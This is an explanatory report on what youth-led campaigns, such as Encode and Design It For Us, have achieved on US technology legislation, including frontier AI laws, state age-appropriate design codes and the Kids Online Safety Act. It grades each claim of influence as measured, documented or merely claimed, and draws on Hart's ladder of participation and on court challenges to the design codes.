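# What youth-led technology campaigns have achieved in legislatures

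## What is a youth-led campaign, and how can it change a bill?

Since about 2018, people in their teens and early twenties have founded campaigns that press legislatures on climate change, children's online safety, privacy and artificial intelligence. Some organise school strikes, while others employ lawyers and negotiate the wording of bills. In the United States, much of the work on technology happens in state capitals. *Free speech battles and age-appropriate balance*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Congress has failed to update the national rules on children's privacy and that states have written their own since 2022. New groups keep appearing. *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users* (Gold, 2026) reported in October on one that wants lawmakers to prevent catastrophic risk, leave states free to legislate, protect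 people from digital fakes and require design that helps users.

Encode, an older group that Sneha Revanur founded as a teenager, says on its home page that it "helped pass" SB 315, an Illinois law on frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which a handful of companies develop. The law makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report dangerous incidents to the state and undergo an outside audit every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

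"Helped pass" might mean that Encode wrote the audit clause, changed a senator's vote, sent a witness to a hearing, added its name to a letter or attended the bill signing. The phrase could also describe a law that would have passed with the same wording without Encode. Anyone who wants to copy the group's methods needs to know which of these happened.

### Who decides

In a youth-led campaign, people under about 25 set the aims and make most of the decisions, though they may have help from adults such as lawyers. If older staff choose the demands and strategy, the campaign is adult-run, even if young people speak, march and appear in the photographs.

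Outsiders can rarely watch a campaign make its decisions, so they tend to rely on labels. Design It For Us (2024) called itself "a youth-led coalition" in a letter to Vermont senators. The ages fit that label, since its co-chair Zamaan Qureshi was 22 when he told another Vermont committee about the group's 200-odd members, in *Testimony of Zamaan Qureshi* (2025). Others use the label more loosely. Fischer, Harrison and Figueroa (2026), in *AI Is Changing Teens' Lives*, recommended three "youth-led coalitions" to policymakers, including GoodforMEdia, and disclosed that Harrison, who directs a youth mental health programme at Stanford, founded and co-leads it. "Student-backed" is a weaker label still, because students can back a bill that adults conceived, wrote and steered. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's Liu and Alajaji (2026), in *Governor Newsom Signs Student-Backed Digital Literacy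 Bills Alongside Misguided Bans*, used it for bills in a package of twelve that also contained a functional ban on social media for under-16s.

Whether a group is youth-led also becomes less clear over time. Revanur is still Encode's president, but its home page now describes "a small advocacy team" and lists ten people, including two co-executive directors, a general counsel and a director of California policy in Sacramento. "Youth-founded" is a safer description of such a group. The change is gradual. It also makes these campaigns harder to study, because a group gains the skills to move bills in the same years that its founders stop being young.

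### Hart's ladder

The usual terms for degrees of youth control come from Roger Hart, a researcher on children's environments at the City University of New York. His UNICEF essay *Children's Participation* (Hart, 1992) describes a ladder with eight rungs, an image he borrowed from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 article on adult participation. From the bottom, the rungs are manipulation, decoration, tokenism, "assigned but informed", "consulted and informed", adult-initiated projects with shared decisions, child-initiated and child-directed projects, and child-initiated projects with decisions shared with adults. Hart counted the lowest three as non-participation.

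In decoration, a child wears a campaign T-shirt and sings at an event with little idea of its purpose and no say in organising it. Tokenism is harder to spot because the child does speak. Hart's example is a conference panel for which adults pick articulate, charming children, prepare them poorly and let the audience assume they represent their peers. A teenager's testimony at a committee hearing raises the same questions of who chose the witness and whether the witness consulted anyone.

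In consultation, adults run the project, but the young people understand the process and adults take their opinions seriously. Hart cited the television company Nickelodeon, which showed cheap versions of new programmes to a panel of children, redesigned the programmes and showed them to the same panel again. Ordinary market research doesn't count as consultation because the children never learn the results. By that standard, a legislator's teen advisory council counts only if its members find out what happened to their advice.

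Young people have control only near the top of Hart's ladder of participation. Hart described New York City high school students who formed a coalition to demand better sex education after seeing too many classmates leave school pregnant. They wrote a proposal with Planned Parenthood. When the Board of Education lost their 8,000 signatures, they petitioned again. They won meetings and a favourable response from the schools' Chancellor, and the schools hired peer counsellors. Hart put the case on the highest rung even though adults helped throughout.

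Some readers objected that children acting alone should rank highest. Hart (2008) answered in *Stepping Back from 'The Ladder'* that starting something and then inviting in others it affects is a higher form of citizenship than simply being in charge. Hart also complained that many people had used the ladder as a measuring tool, which it was never meant to be, and UNICEF's *Why participation matters* records the criticism that it implies a linear hierarchy. The ladder is also an imperfect fit for legislative campaigns, because Hart was writing about people up to 18 in community projects such as parks, and a 22-year-old lobbyist is legally an adult. Its rungs describe control rather than effect, so a campaign on a low rung might sway a vote when one on a high rung does not.

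### Where an outsider can affect a bill

The word "sponsor" means different things in different legislatures. In Congress, and among Illinois reporters, it means the legislator whose name is on the bill. In California that legislator is the "author", and the sponsor is the person or group that brought the author the idea or the wording (Micheli, 2024, *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*). "Organisational sponsor" is a clearer name for the Californian kind.

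A bill begins when a legislator decides that a problem deserves a law. Outsiders can bring a problem to a legislator's attention, though events often do this instead. Qureshi dates his own activism to September 2021, when the whistleblower Frances Haugen came forward with internal Facebook documents.

Outsiders can also supply a bill's text. Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, found that 40 per cent of the bills that California legislators introduced between 1993 and 2014 listed an outside sponsor, as did over 60 per cent of those that became law. Sponsors do varying amounts of work, and the public broadcaster KQED found no clear threshold for how much a group must do to count as one.

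The bill then goes to committee. A California bill that costs the state money must pass the Appropriations Committee in each house as well as the committee for its subject, according to the California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms*. Staff write an analysis before each hearing, and outsiders testify. Much also happens in private. CalMatters (2024), a news site that covers the state government, reported that legislators sometimes withdraw their bills after learning in private talks that the bills will fail, and that some Assembly speakers made members prove they had the votes before a hearing.

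Bargaining at this stage can reshape a bill. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, returned to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on 11 September of that year, six days after its latest amendments. The committee's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes made to meet opponents' objections, which included removing the requirement for independent audits and whistleblower protection for contractors, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Staff added that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Student volunteers would struggle to follow changes at that speed, which is one reason for a campaign to hire a policy director in Sacramento.

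The bill then needs a majority in each house, which is 41 votes in the California Assembly and 21 in the state Senate. Passing a bill in Congress is harder, because most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and a bill that has not passed when a two-year Congress ends must start again. Advocates in Washington therefore try to add a paragraph to a large bill that Congress has to pass anyway. Encode says its provision on keeping the decision to launch nuclear weapons in human hands became law as part of the annual defence bill.

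A bill that passes both chambers goes to the governor or, in Congress, the president, who can veto it. In May 2024 the advocacy group Accountable Tech hailed Vermont as the third state to pass an age-appropriate design code, a law that requires online services likely to attract minors to set high privacy defaults and limit harmful design features. Governor Phil Scott vetoed the bill. The Vermont House voted to override the veto but the Senate did not, and the state did not enact a code until 2025. In California, an override requires a two-thirds vote in each house. A veto can also lead to a new bill. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI, and convened an expert group. SB 53, a less strict bill, set out to implement that group's report.

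The outcome can still change after a bill is signed. Companies can sue, and courts blocked part of California's design code on free-speech grounds. Advocates who are not parties to a case can file a "friend of the court" brief. Agencies may write detailed rules under a law, usually after taking public comments, but legislators decide how much to leave to them. In SB 53, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covers by regulation, and instead asked the Department of Technology for yearly recommendations.

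Later legislators can amend or repeal a law, and California voters can force a referendum on a new one if enough of them sign a petition. Congress can also block state laws, which lawyers call federal preemption. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. State laws can also have national effects. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that California, New York and Illinois have created a de facto national standard, because the big developers operate in all three.

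### Inside and outside work

Campaigners divide their work into inside and outside work. Inside work is drafting, negotiating with legislators and staff, and testifying. Outside work is strikes, rallies, mass messages and media coverage, meant to make inaction uncomfortable for politicians. The young people Qureshi described to the Vermont committee had done both. They had testified before their own legislatures, flown to Washington and held rallies.

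Working with legislators and campaigning in public depend on each other. A union official told KQED that sponsoring a bill meant working closely with the bill's author and playing a big role in the public campaign to pass it. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, argued that reforms often need both elite and grassroots support, because opposition from either group can defeat them. They added that tactics become less effective with overuse. Flooding Congress with phone calls once signalled mass support but became nearly useless when everybody did it.

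### What would have happened anyway

A campaign's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and for legislation it is unusually hard even to estimate.

Several groups have claimed credit for Maryland's design code, enacted in May 2024. Qureshi said that Design It For Us "helped support" its passage, and Accountable Tech said that it "worked to pass" the law. 5Rights Foundation's *Child protection laws signed in Maryland and passed in Vermont* (2024) says that the British-founded children's charity had supported the bill since its introduction. Common Sense Media's *Common Sense and a Coalition of Partners Score Two Wins* also claims credit. These claims may all be true, but the bill was a priority for the leaders of both chambers and passed unanimously, so no group can say that it supplied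 the deciding vote. Any influence must have come earlier, when leaders chose their priorities or settled the text.

Scandals create a different problem, because the same event can prompt both the campaign and the law. Haugen's disclosures drew Qureshi into activism in September 2021, and California enacted its design code a year later. Without young campaigners, angry parents and embarrassed legislators might have produced a similar code, a weaker one, or none.

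Failed campaigns also leave fewer records than successful ones. If a bill's author drops it after a private conversation, there may never be a vote to show who supported or opposed it. Campaigns also seldom advertise their defeats. Encode, for example, has eight entries under "Recent wins" and none for SB 1047. Readers who see only the successes will overrate the tactics behind them. Teles and Schmitt judged the success rate to be low. They compared two very large American campaigns from the same period, one on health care and one on a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. The health care bill became law in 2010, while the cap-and-trade bill never reached the Senate floor, and they thought luck might explain most of the difference.

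Even when a bill has undisputedly passed, a campaign's effect on it needs to be examined. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by technology companies had weakened SB 53 before it became law. A sponsor's impact on SB 53 could lie in the clauses that survived, a narrower claim than credit for the whole statute and an easier one to check.

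### Three grades of evidence

This report calls a claim of influence *measured* if a study with a comparison group supports it, *documented* if a public record ties the campaign to a text or a vote, and *claimed* if the only evidence is what the campaign and its allies say.

In California's 2013–14 legislative session, 67 per cent of bills with a listed sponsor became law, against 43 per cent of all bills, according to KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law*. The gap between sponsored and unsponsored bills was wider still, because the second figure includes sponsored bills. Sponsored bills may differ from others in other ways, so Kroeger used matching to compare them with unsponsored bills that had similar recorded characteristics, and found that sponsored bills were still more likely to pass. Matching cannot correct for unrecorded differences, and groups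 may choose to sponsor bills they already expect to pass. The sponsors in Kroeger's data also include the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, so the result describes outside groups in general and may not hold for a small group run by students.

In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed Encode (then called Encode Justice), the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sponsors. California law does not require legislators to disclose sponsors, but there is a strong norm of doing so. The listing shows that Encode had a recognised part in the bill, but not which sentences it wrote or whether the other two sponsors could have managed without it. In a release, the Economic Security Project (2025), an affiliate of the third sponsor, traces the law to the recommendations of Newsom's expert group.

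On the evidence so far, Encode's part in the Illinois law is graded only as claimed. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) names the policy director of Secure AI as one of the advocates who helped shape the bill, but does not mention Encode. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill, the House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. Legislators modelled it on the California and New York laws, and Capitol News Illinois reported that industry lobbyists were urging a common standard. None of this shows that Encode's claim is false. A witness list that includes Encode, an amendment that matches wording the group had circulated, or a legislator's statement on the record would be enough to raise the grade by one level.

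## What did young campaigners win with state design codes for children?

Design It For Us claims more credit than Encode does in Illinois. Qureshi told Vermont senators in 2025 that the campaign "successfully advocated for" California's age-appropriate design code, the first in the United States, which the legislature passed unanimously in 2022. Maryland, Nebraska, Vermont and South Carolina have since enacted codes too. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, has sued over all of these laws except Nebraska's, and federal courts have blocked the most far-reaching parts of California's.

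### What a design code requires

The idea came from Britain, which approved its Age Appropriate Design Code in 2020 and has required companies to follow it since September 2021. The 5Rights Foundation promotes the code as a model for other countries. Companies must build privacy and safety into a product before a child uses it, so that less depends on parents changing the settings. They must also act in the "best interests" of children. Marissa Edmund explains in *Cracking the Code(s)*, a guide from the Family Online Safety Institute, that Britain has a settled account of children's rights because it ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The United States has not ratified it, and American judges have struggled with the phrase "best interests."

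California's code covers for-profit businesses above a certain size if children under 18 are likely to use their services. The statute has six tests of whether children are likely to use a service, including advertising aimed at children, cartoons or games that appeal to them, and evidence that many children already use it. *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2026), the latest appeal ruling on the law, held that meeting any one test is enough, so the code can cover an app that wasn't designed for children.

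The table lists the main duties. Its second column groups the clauses as in Loeb & Loeb's *Ninth Circuit Rules Parts of California Age-Appropriate Design Code Are Effective* (2026), a law firm's guide to the ruling.

| What a business must do or avoid | After the ruling of 12 March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Assess in writing how its handling of data could harm children, and reduce the risks | Blocked |
| Estimate users' ages, or give every user a child's protections | Enforceable |
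| Set children's privacy settings to high by default | Enforceable, though NetChoice appears to dispute it |
| Write its terms and privacy policy in language that suits the children using the service | Enforceable |
| Show children an obvious signal when a parent or anyone else is monitoring or tracking them | Enforceable |
| Provide simple tools for using privacy rights and reporting concerns | Enforceable |
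| Never use a child's data in ways it has reason to know are "materially detrimental" to the child | Blocked |
| Avoid profiling children by default | Blocked |
| Avoid collecting, selling or keeping data that the service does not need, or reusing data for a new purpose | Blocked |
| Avoid collecting a child's precise location by default | Enforceable |
| Avoid "dark patterns", meaning interfaces that manipulate children into giving up data or privacy | Blocked |
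| Use data gathered for estimating age for nothing else | Enforceable |

Some of the data clauses have exceptions, such as when a company can show a compelling reason that a practice serves children's best interests. The Attorney General enforces the code and can seek up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

### From one bill to a standing coalition

In 2022 Design It For Us was a campaign for the California bill, backed by the adult-run group Accountable Tech. Qureshi and others turned it into a permanent coalition in March 2023. By early 2024 it had supported design codes in Maryland, Minnesota, Vermont and Illinois, as well as three bills in Congress.

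The coalition's demands follow the British model closely. It wants the strictest privacy settings by default, products designed for children's safety, no tracking without notice, no use of children's data to target harmful material at them, and tools that let young people manage their own privacy. Qureshi argued for these rules from experience. He described classmates who developed anxiety, depression and worries about their bodies, partly because of what social media kept showing them, and said that he and his peers were "hooked on platforms we don't have the tools to get off of". He also argued against leaving the job to parents, citing a Washington Post report that fewer than 10 per cent of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on by the end of 2022.

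The only evidence that the campaign influenced California's code is the campaign's own account, so the effect is graded "claimed". The vote was unanimous, as it was for Maryland's code, so any influence must have come earlier. The bill's drafters could also take its basic wording from a code already in force in Britain.

### Maryland

Maryland's first design code bill passed its House committee by 16 votes to 6 in 2023 and the full House by 110 to 26, but it did not become law that year. The sponsors tried again in 2024 with a new version, which passed unanimously on 6 April. Governor Wes Moore signed it on 9 May.

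In the Maryland General Assembly's *HB 603 Testimony* (2024), Delegate Jared Solomon, one of the sponsors, described how the new bill differed from the earlier one. The new bill defined "best interests of children" to mean that a company must not use a child's data, or design a product, in a way that benefits the company at the child's expense and causes one of several listed harms, including material physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm and discrimination. The sponsors changed "likely" to "reasonably likely" in the test of which services the law covers, in answer to complaints that it would reach every website. They also dropped the duty to estimate ages and added a clause that nothing in the law stops children from searching for whatever they like.

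Solomon credited these changes to "key feedback from various stakeholders" and to lessons from California, where a federal judge had blocked the whole law in 2023. Young people may have been among the stakeholders, but the hearing records suggest that others asked for the changes. Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2024) lists the witnesses for the Senate Finance Committee's hearing on 14 February. Arielle Geismar and Sam Park spoke in person for Design It For Us, and Mara Babb spoke for a regional association of student councils and submitted a resolution. All three registered in favour without asking for amendments. The only two entries asking for amendments came from the Attorney General's consumer protection division.

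The young witnesses were also a small part of the support. More than 40 people and organisations registered in favour, including 5Rights, Common Sense Media, the state teachers' union, paediatricians, school nurses, an Episcopal diocese and a county fire department. Todd and Mia Minor testified as parents. Pluribus News reported that their son Matthew died in 2019, aged 12, after he tried a "blackout challenge" from social media. It would be hard to separate the effect of a student's testimony from that of bereaved parents in the same room. Eight registered against the bill, including the technology industry groups NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Neither youth organisation signed up when the Senate's bill reached a House committee on 28 March, though the House had already heard its own version in February.

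The best evidence for young people's influence is a remark by Solomon, a former teacher who sponsored the bill. While other states were trying to ban young people from social media or require strict parental controls, Solomon told the committee that the design code was attractive because it "includes and centers young people fighting for a pluralistic internet". The remark is in the public record and documents a link between young campaigners and the choice of bill. The link is loose, because Solomon named no organisation, had sponsored the same kind of bill the year before, and had good reason to flatter the bill's supporters. Any effect on the bill's wording or the votes has been claimed but not documented.

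Solomon's testimony also contains a page or more of quotations about the harms of social media, almost all from school officials. The only pupil quoted, an eighth-grader, was speaking at a press conference about a lawsuit against Meta, and the quotation does not mention the bill. Using a pupil's words this way is close to decoration on Hart's ladder, though Solomon praises young people's part in the campaign in the same testimony.

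### Vermont's failure and success

Qureshi was in his last year at American University in Washington when he testified for Vermont's first bill on 27 February 2024. He spoke before the industry's witnesses and used most of his time to answer arguments he expected them to make. He rejected the claim that companies could not comply, saying that Britain already had such a law and "the internet is not broken". He cited the bill's ban on discriminatory design in response to the charge that it would harm LGBTQ+ children, and said that it did not require companies to verify anyone's age or identity.

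Adult groups worked alongside the coalition throughout. In 2024, the advocacy organisation Issue One brought in the former congressional leader Dick Gephardt and a former lieutenant governor of Massachusetts to testify (Issue One, 2025). *The Vermont Kids Code* (Irwin, 2024) made the same constitutional argument as Qureshi, that the bill governed data and design, not content. Allies who agree on their arguments beforehand are more persuasive, but outsiders then can't tell whose argument convinced a senator.

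Late in the session, legislators folded the code into H.121, a broad data privacy bill. NetChoice had already requested a veto from Governor Phil Scott, urging the state to wait until the California lawsuit was over (NetChoice, 2024). Scott vetoed H.121 five days after it reached his desk on 7 June, and the override failed in the Senate. Issue One blamed an "extensive state-wide Big Tech lobbying campaign". ungovr's *Vermont* (2026), an unofficial guide to the state's laws, attributes the veto to First Amendment concerns. Both could be right, since the lobbyists were raising the First Amendment. According to 5Rights, the legislature had passed H.121 unanimously. If so, that support did not hold once the governor opposed the bill, which is a reason to be cautious about unanimous votes elsewhere.

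In 2025 the code came back as a separate bill, S.69. Qureshi testified again on 18 February. Later that week the committee heard from the state's Attorney General, the Center for Humane Technology and the Chamber of Progress, among others, according to the Vermont General Assembly's *S.69 (Act 63)* (2025). The bill became law on 12 June.

The successful bill differs from the failed one in several ways. It is a standalone bill, so objections to Vermont's general privacy rules could no longer defeat it. It requires companies to make sure, as far as they reasonably can, that their products do not cause minors emotional distress, lead them to compulsive use or discriminate against them. Adults cannot message minors or comment on their accounts unless the minor allows it. The Attorney General writes the detailed rules, including rules on "age assurance", a broad term for methods of working out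 whether a user is a child. The age assurance provision is a departure from the earlier bill, which Qureshi had defended in 2024 as free of any age-verification mandate, although age assurance need not involve an identity check.

None of these changes traces to a young witness. NetChoice, which opposed the bill, said in its *Legislative Analysis* (2025) that the drafters were adjusting it to the latest ruling against California. Qureshi's written testimony proposed no amendments in either year. It summarised the code's requirements in the same sentence both times, although the bills differed, and the 2024 version said the coalition had been founded "this March", although it was then eleven months old. Small groups working in several states at once normally reuse scripts. The reuse suggests that Qureshi came to Vermont to speak for the bill and answer its opponents, while others handled the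 drafting. The coalition did take part in Vermont, but its effect on the text or the votes is claimed rather than documented.

### Nebraska and South Carolina

The design code spread beyond the places where the coalition had focused. Nebraska's Republican governor, Jim Pillen, requested his state's bill. It gives minors controls, such as limits on screen time and the option of a feed in date order, instead of imposing a general duty to prevent harm. At first it applied only to companies that earned at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data, which would have left out many large platforms. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026), an amendment removed that revenue threshold from 17 July 2026.

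South Carolina's code took effect as soon as it became law, on 5 February 2026. It requires reasonable care in designing services and using minors' data. Qureshi's account of the coalition's successes dates from February 2025, before either state had enacted its code, so it does not cover these laws.

### The free-speech argument

The First Amendment bars American governments from restricting speech in most circumstances, and courts are especially hard on laws that restrict speech because of its content. NetChoice argues that design codes do this indirectly, because a company that must protect children from harm will have to judge which articles, videos and posts might upset them, and will then hide or remove some. The association said in its Maryland complaint, quoted in The Daily Record's *Big Tech lawsuit over MD ‘Kids Code’ can move forward, judge rules* (2025), that the law makes websites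 "act as government speech police". Bos's *Testimony from NetChoice* (2025) reports that The New York Times filed a brief on NetChoice's side in California. Goldman, in *Challenge to Maryland’s “Kid Code” Survives Motion to Dismiss*, called California's code a "segregate-and-suppress law" and said other states had copied it despite obvious constitutional problems.

Supporters reply that a code regulates how companies handle data and build products, without limiting what children can search for or requiring anyone to take down posts. MediaPost's *NetChoice Can Proceed With Challenge To Maryland* reports that Maryland's Attorney General similarly argued in court that the code is a consumer protection law about commercial conduct.

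The California case has tested both positions. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, kept the block on the written risk assessments. The statute required companies to consider harmful content in these assessments, so the state was making them give opinions about speech. The supporters' reply failed there because the clause did concern content.

California did better in court in March 2026. NetChoice had challenged the whole law on its face, meaning in all its applications, instead of showing how it would harm a particular company. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, such a challenger must show the full range of a law's effects and prove that the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the rest. Smith found that NetChoice had talked mostly about companies that publish content and had not squarely addressed any of the ride-hailing, ticketing and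 payment apps that California said might also be covered. The court also noted that a company can avoid estimating users' ages by giving every user a child's privacy protections. Because these were failures of proof, NetChoice can return with more evidence or a narrower case, and its litigation co-director promised to do so.

The same ruling went against the state on vagueness, a separate constitutional rule that a law must state clearly what it forbids. California said that "materially detrimental" obviously covered things like connecting a child with an abuser. The judges asked whether it also covered lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings, and observed that a company with millions of young users might be liable because one of them suffered. They also rejected the state's comparison with family courts, which apply a "best interests" test to one child at a time after hearing the facts,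 whereas a company would have to apply it to every child at once, in advance. The vagueness problem would remain even if the law concerned data rather than speech, because a rule about data also has to be clear.

Marmor (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, warned that the terms the court rejected also appear in other states' laws. Maryland is in a somewhat stronger position because its legislators defined "best interests" two years before the ruling. Its code still requires risk assessments, although it ties them to the newly defined duty. A federal judge refused to dismiss NetChoice's Maryland case in November 2025 without deciding whether the law was constitutional. In July 2026 the judge let NetChoice add a claim that the code burdens trade between states, according to MLex's *NetChoice can add commerce clause claim in Maryland Kids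 Code challenge* (2026).

NetChoice sued Vermont on 24 November 2026, arguing that the state has not clearly defined "proportionate" age assurance and that companies will have to collect sensitive information from adults as well as children (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*). Qureshi dismissed a similar privacy objection in 2024, but by his account the bill had no such mandate then, so the objection carries more weight against the enacted law.

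### What is in force

Maryland's code has been in force since October 2024, Nebraska's since January 2026 and South Carolina's since February 2026. No injunction blocked any of them in June 2026, when the law firm Loeb & Loeb surveyed the state laws. California's code is partly enforceable while the case continues in the lower court. The survey lists California's limits on data use among the clauses that became enforceable in March, but the appeal ruling kept them blocked. Vermont's code takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it first, according to *Big tech sues Vermont over law designed to protect kids’ privacy* (Robinson, 2026). Vermont was still revising the rules in November, and CCIA (2026), the computer industry association that had opposed Maryland's bill, was asking for more time to comply.

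Some of what the young campaigners wanted reached American teenagers through voluntary changes by companies. 5Rights attributes more than 120 changes on major platforms to design codes, such as default privacy for under-18s on YouTube and Snapchat. The foundation is counting the successes of its own model, so the number needs some caution. Still, Solomon's testimony cites a TikTok executive who told the US Senate in October 2021, about a year before California had a code, that the company had voluntarily brought much of the British code to the United States. Companies can withdraw voluntary changes, though doing so can lead to a fine where a state code is in force.

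## What did young people do for and against the Kids Online Safety Act?

Young people campaigned both for and against the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced in 2022. Two youth groups, Design It For Us and the Young People's Alliance, campaigned for the bill alongside parents whose children had died. High school students and LGBTQ young people campaigned against it because they feared that platforms would hide information they relied on. The Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3 on 30 July 2024, but the full House never voted on it. In June 2026 the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, without the clause that had caused most of the argument.

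### The duty of care

That clause creates a duty of care, which legally requires platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent listed harms to minors. Under the Senate bill, companies must "exercise reasonable care" when they design a platform, the Connecticut news site CT Mirror (2026) reported. The duty covers features such as endless scroll and algorithmic recommendations. The listed harms include eating disorders, depression, anxiety, compulsive use, substance use disorders, and physical and sexual abuse.

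A company would break the law only if it could have foreseen the harm and failed to do what a careful company would have done. A teenager becoming depressed would not be enough on its own. But if a company's own research showed that autoplay kept 13-year-olds awake, for example, and it left autoplay on for them, an enforcer such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have a case to argue.

The rest of the bill resembles a state design code. It applies to social media, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming. Minors would get protective settings by default, and they and their parents could turn off infinite scroll and autoplay and opt out of algorithmic recommendations. Platforms would also have to take users' reports of harm and reply to them. The House has accepted similar controls, so the two chambers have disagreed mainly over the duty of care.

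### July 2024

By the summer of 2024 KOSA had far more support than it needed, but any one senator can stop the Senate from passing a bill quickly by unanimous consent. Communications Daily's *Wyden and Paul Maintain Roadblock Against Schumer on Kids’ Bill* (2024) reported on 17 July that Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, were still refusing consent. Paul opposed the bill on censorship grounds. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, then decided to give the bill floor time, and campaigners from both sides went to the Capitol.

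On 25 July, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) brought more than 300 high school students to ask congressional offices for a no vote on the bill. The students were finishing its National Advocacy Institute, a week-long course taught by lawyers, lobbyists and community activists. The ACLU had opposed the bill before they arrived, so this was an adult-run campaign with young participants, though they were better prepared than the children in Hart's examples of tokenism. Anjali Verma, who was 17, made the modest claim that "some of us don't think it will make us safer."

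The lobby day had little or no effect on the vote five days later. Seventy-two senators had already signed on to the bill, and Wyden and Paul had opposed it before the students reached the Capitol. That early support also makes it hard to credit the bill's young supporters with the result, unless they helped persuade some of the cosponsors.

On the day of the vote, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office published *What They Are Saying* (2024), a collection of supporters' statements. It opens with Maurine Molak, whose 16-year-old son David died by suicide after being bullied on social media. Zamaan Qureshi of Design It For Us comes after two dozen others, including the companies Snap and Pinterest. Qureshi praised colleagues who had "come back to the Capitol over and over to tell their stories." The collection shows that the bill's sponsors treated Design It For Us as an ally, but the only evidence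 that the group's visits won votes is its own claim.

Opponents tried again in September, on the day the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a version of KOSA. *Hundreds of youth beg progressive lawmakers to stand up for them*, from the digital rights organisation Fight for the Future, announced a letter from LGBTQ young people to the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-leaning House Democrats. The organisation gathered their comments on a website. A closeted young person in Arkansas with strict Mormon parents wrote that losing online resources would mean losing "a part of myself." Some contributors were probably adults, since they described their childhoods in the past tense.

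A letter like this can reach people who cannot take part in a lobby day. Sarah Philips, a campaigner at Fight for the Future, said some of the writers lived in unaccepting households or lacked the time or money to lobby in Washington. But the organisation also said that hundreds of thousands of young people had called and emailed Congress, and that lawmakers had largely dismissed them. The number is the campaign's own, but if it is right, lawmakers responded much as Teles and Schmitt would have predicted. The letter's audience was also limited, because Republicans controlled the House and Speaker Mike Johnson decided whether the bill reached the floor.

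### Whether design can be separated from speech

The best argument for the duty is that it puts the work of protecting young users on the company that builds the product. Settings and parental controls help only the families that use them, and Qureshi had told Vermont senators that few parents supervised their teenagers' Instagram accounts. Opting out of one feature does little if a company can replace it with another that is just as hard to stop using, but a general duty would cover the replacement too. Supporters add that a company can turn off autoplay at midnight without judging any video, and Blumenthal calls the bill "content neutral" for this reason.

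Opponents reply with the argument that NetChoice makes against the design codes, and it is strongest for recommendation systems. The harm from recommendations depends partly on what the system recommends, whereas endless scroll works the same way whatever the posts are about. A post about recovering from an eating disorder can look much like one that encourages starvation, and software has to sort millions of posts. The cheapest way for a platform to avoid a lawsuit may be to stop recommending anything on the subject. In its response to the Senate vote, the ACLU (2024) argued that the bill defined "design features" so broadly that platforms would censor material on sexual health, gender identity and help for eating disorders. A teenager who can ask a parent or a school nurse about these subjects would lose less than the one in Arkansas.

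The second worry is about who enforces the duty. John Perrino, an expert at the Internet Society who has taken no position on the bill, told the cybersecurity news site The Record that the view of what is reasonable could change "from administration to administration." Philips wrote that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, planned to use KOSA to censor material for transgender young people and people seeking abortions. Heritage staff endorsed KOSA in the collection of statements from Blackburn's office, where they wrote about addictive products and parents' powers and did not mention LGBTQ content.

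The sponsors changed the text in response to these worries. The version the Senate passed in 2024 already aimed the duty at design features instead of speech. Some LGBTQ groups dropped their opposition after a revision, but the ACLU did not. When Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced the bill on 14 May 2025, they added language meant to stop the government from enforcing the duty based on users' protected speech, according to *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act* (2025) by EDUCAUSE, a higher education technology association.

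The 2025 change addresses the fear of a hostile regulator fairly well. It does less to address the fear that cautious companies will hide posts to protect themselves, because they can do that without any official asking them to.

These revisions are the opponents' clearest achievement. The public record links them to the censorship objection, but not to young people in particular. The wording about design features was in the bill before the Senate voted, so a lobby day five days before the vote is unlikely to have produced it. Young people could have had some influence on the 2025 revision, which came after both the lobby day and the letter. But it also came after Speaker Johnson had raised free-speech objections, and the sponsors needed his agreement to get a vote.

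### The House removes the duty

House leaders did not schedule a vote on KOSA in 2024, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Johnson said in December that lawmakers had to be sure the duty of care did not "open the door for violations of free speech." The ACLU students had made the same argument, but so had Paul, civil liberties lawyers and the technology industry.

In March 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the first KIDS Act by 28 votes to 24, on party lines. This was at least the third House Republican rewrite of KOSA in two years, The Washington Times (2026) reported, and House Democrats had opposed each one for removing important protections. Fight for the Future had asked Democrats to reject KOSA for going too far, but Democrats mostly complained that the Republican versions did too little.

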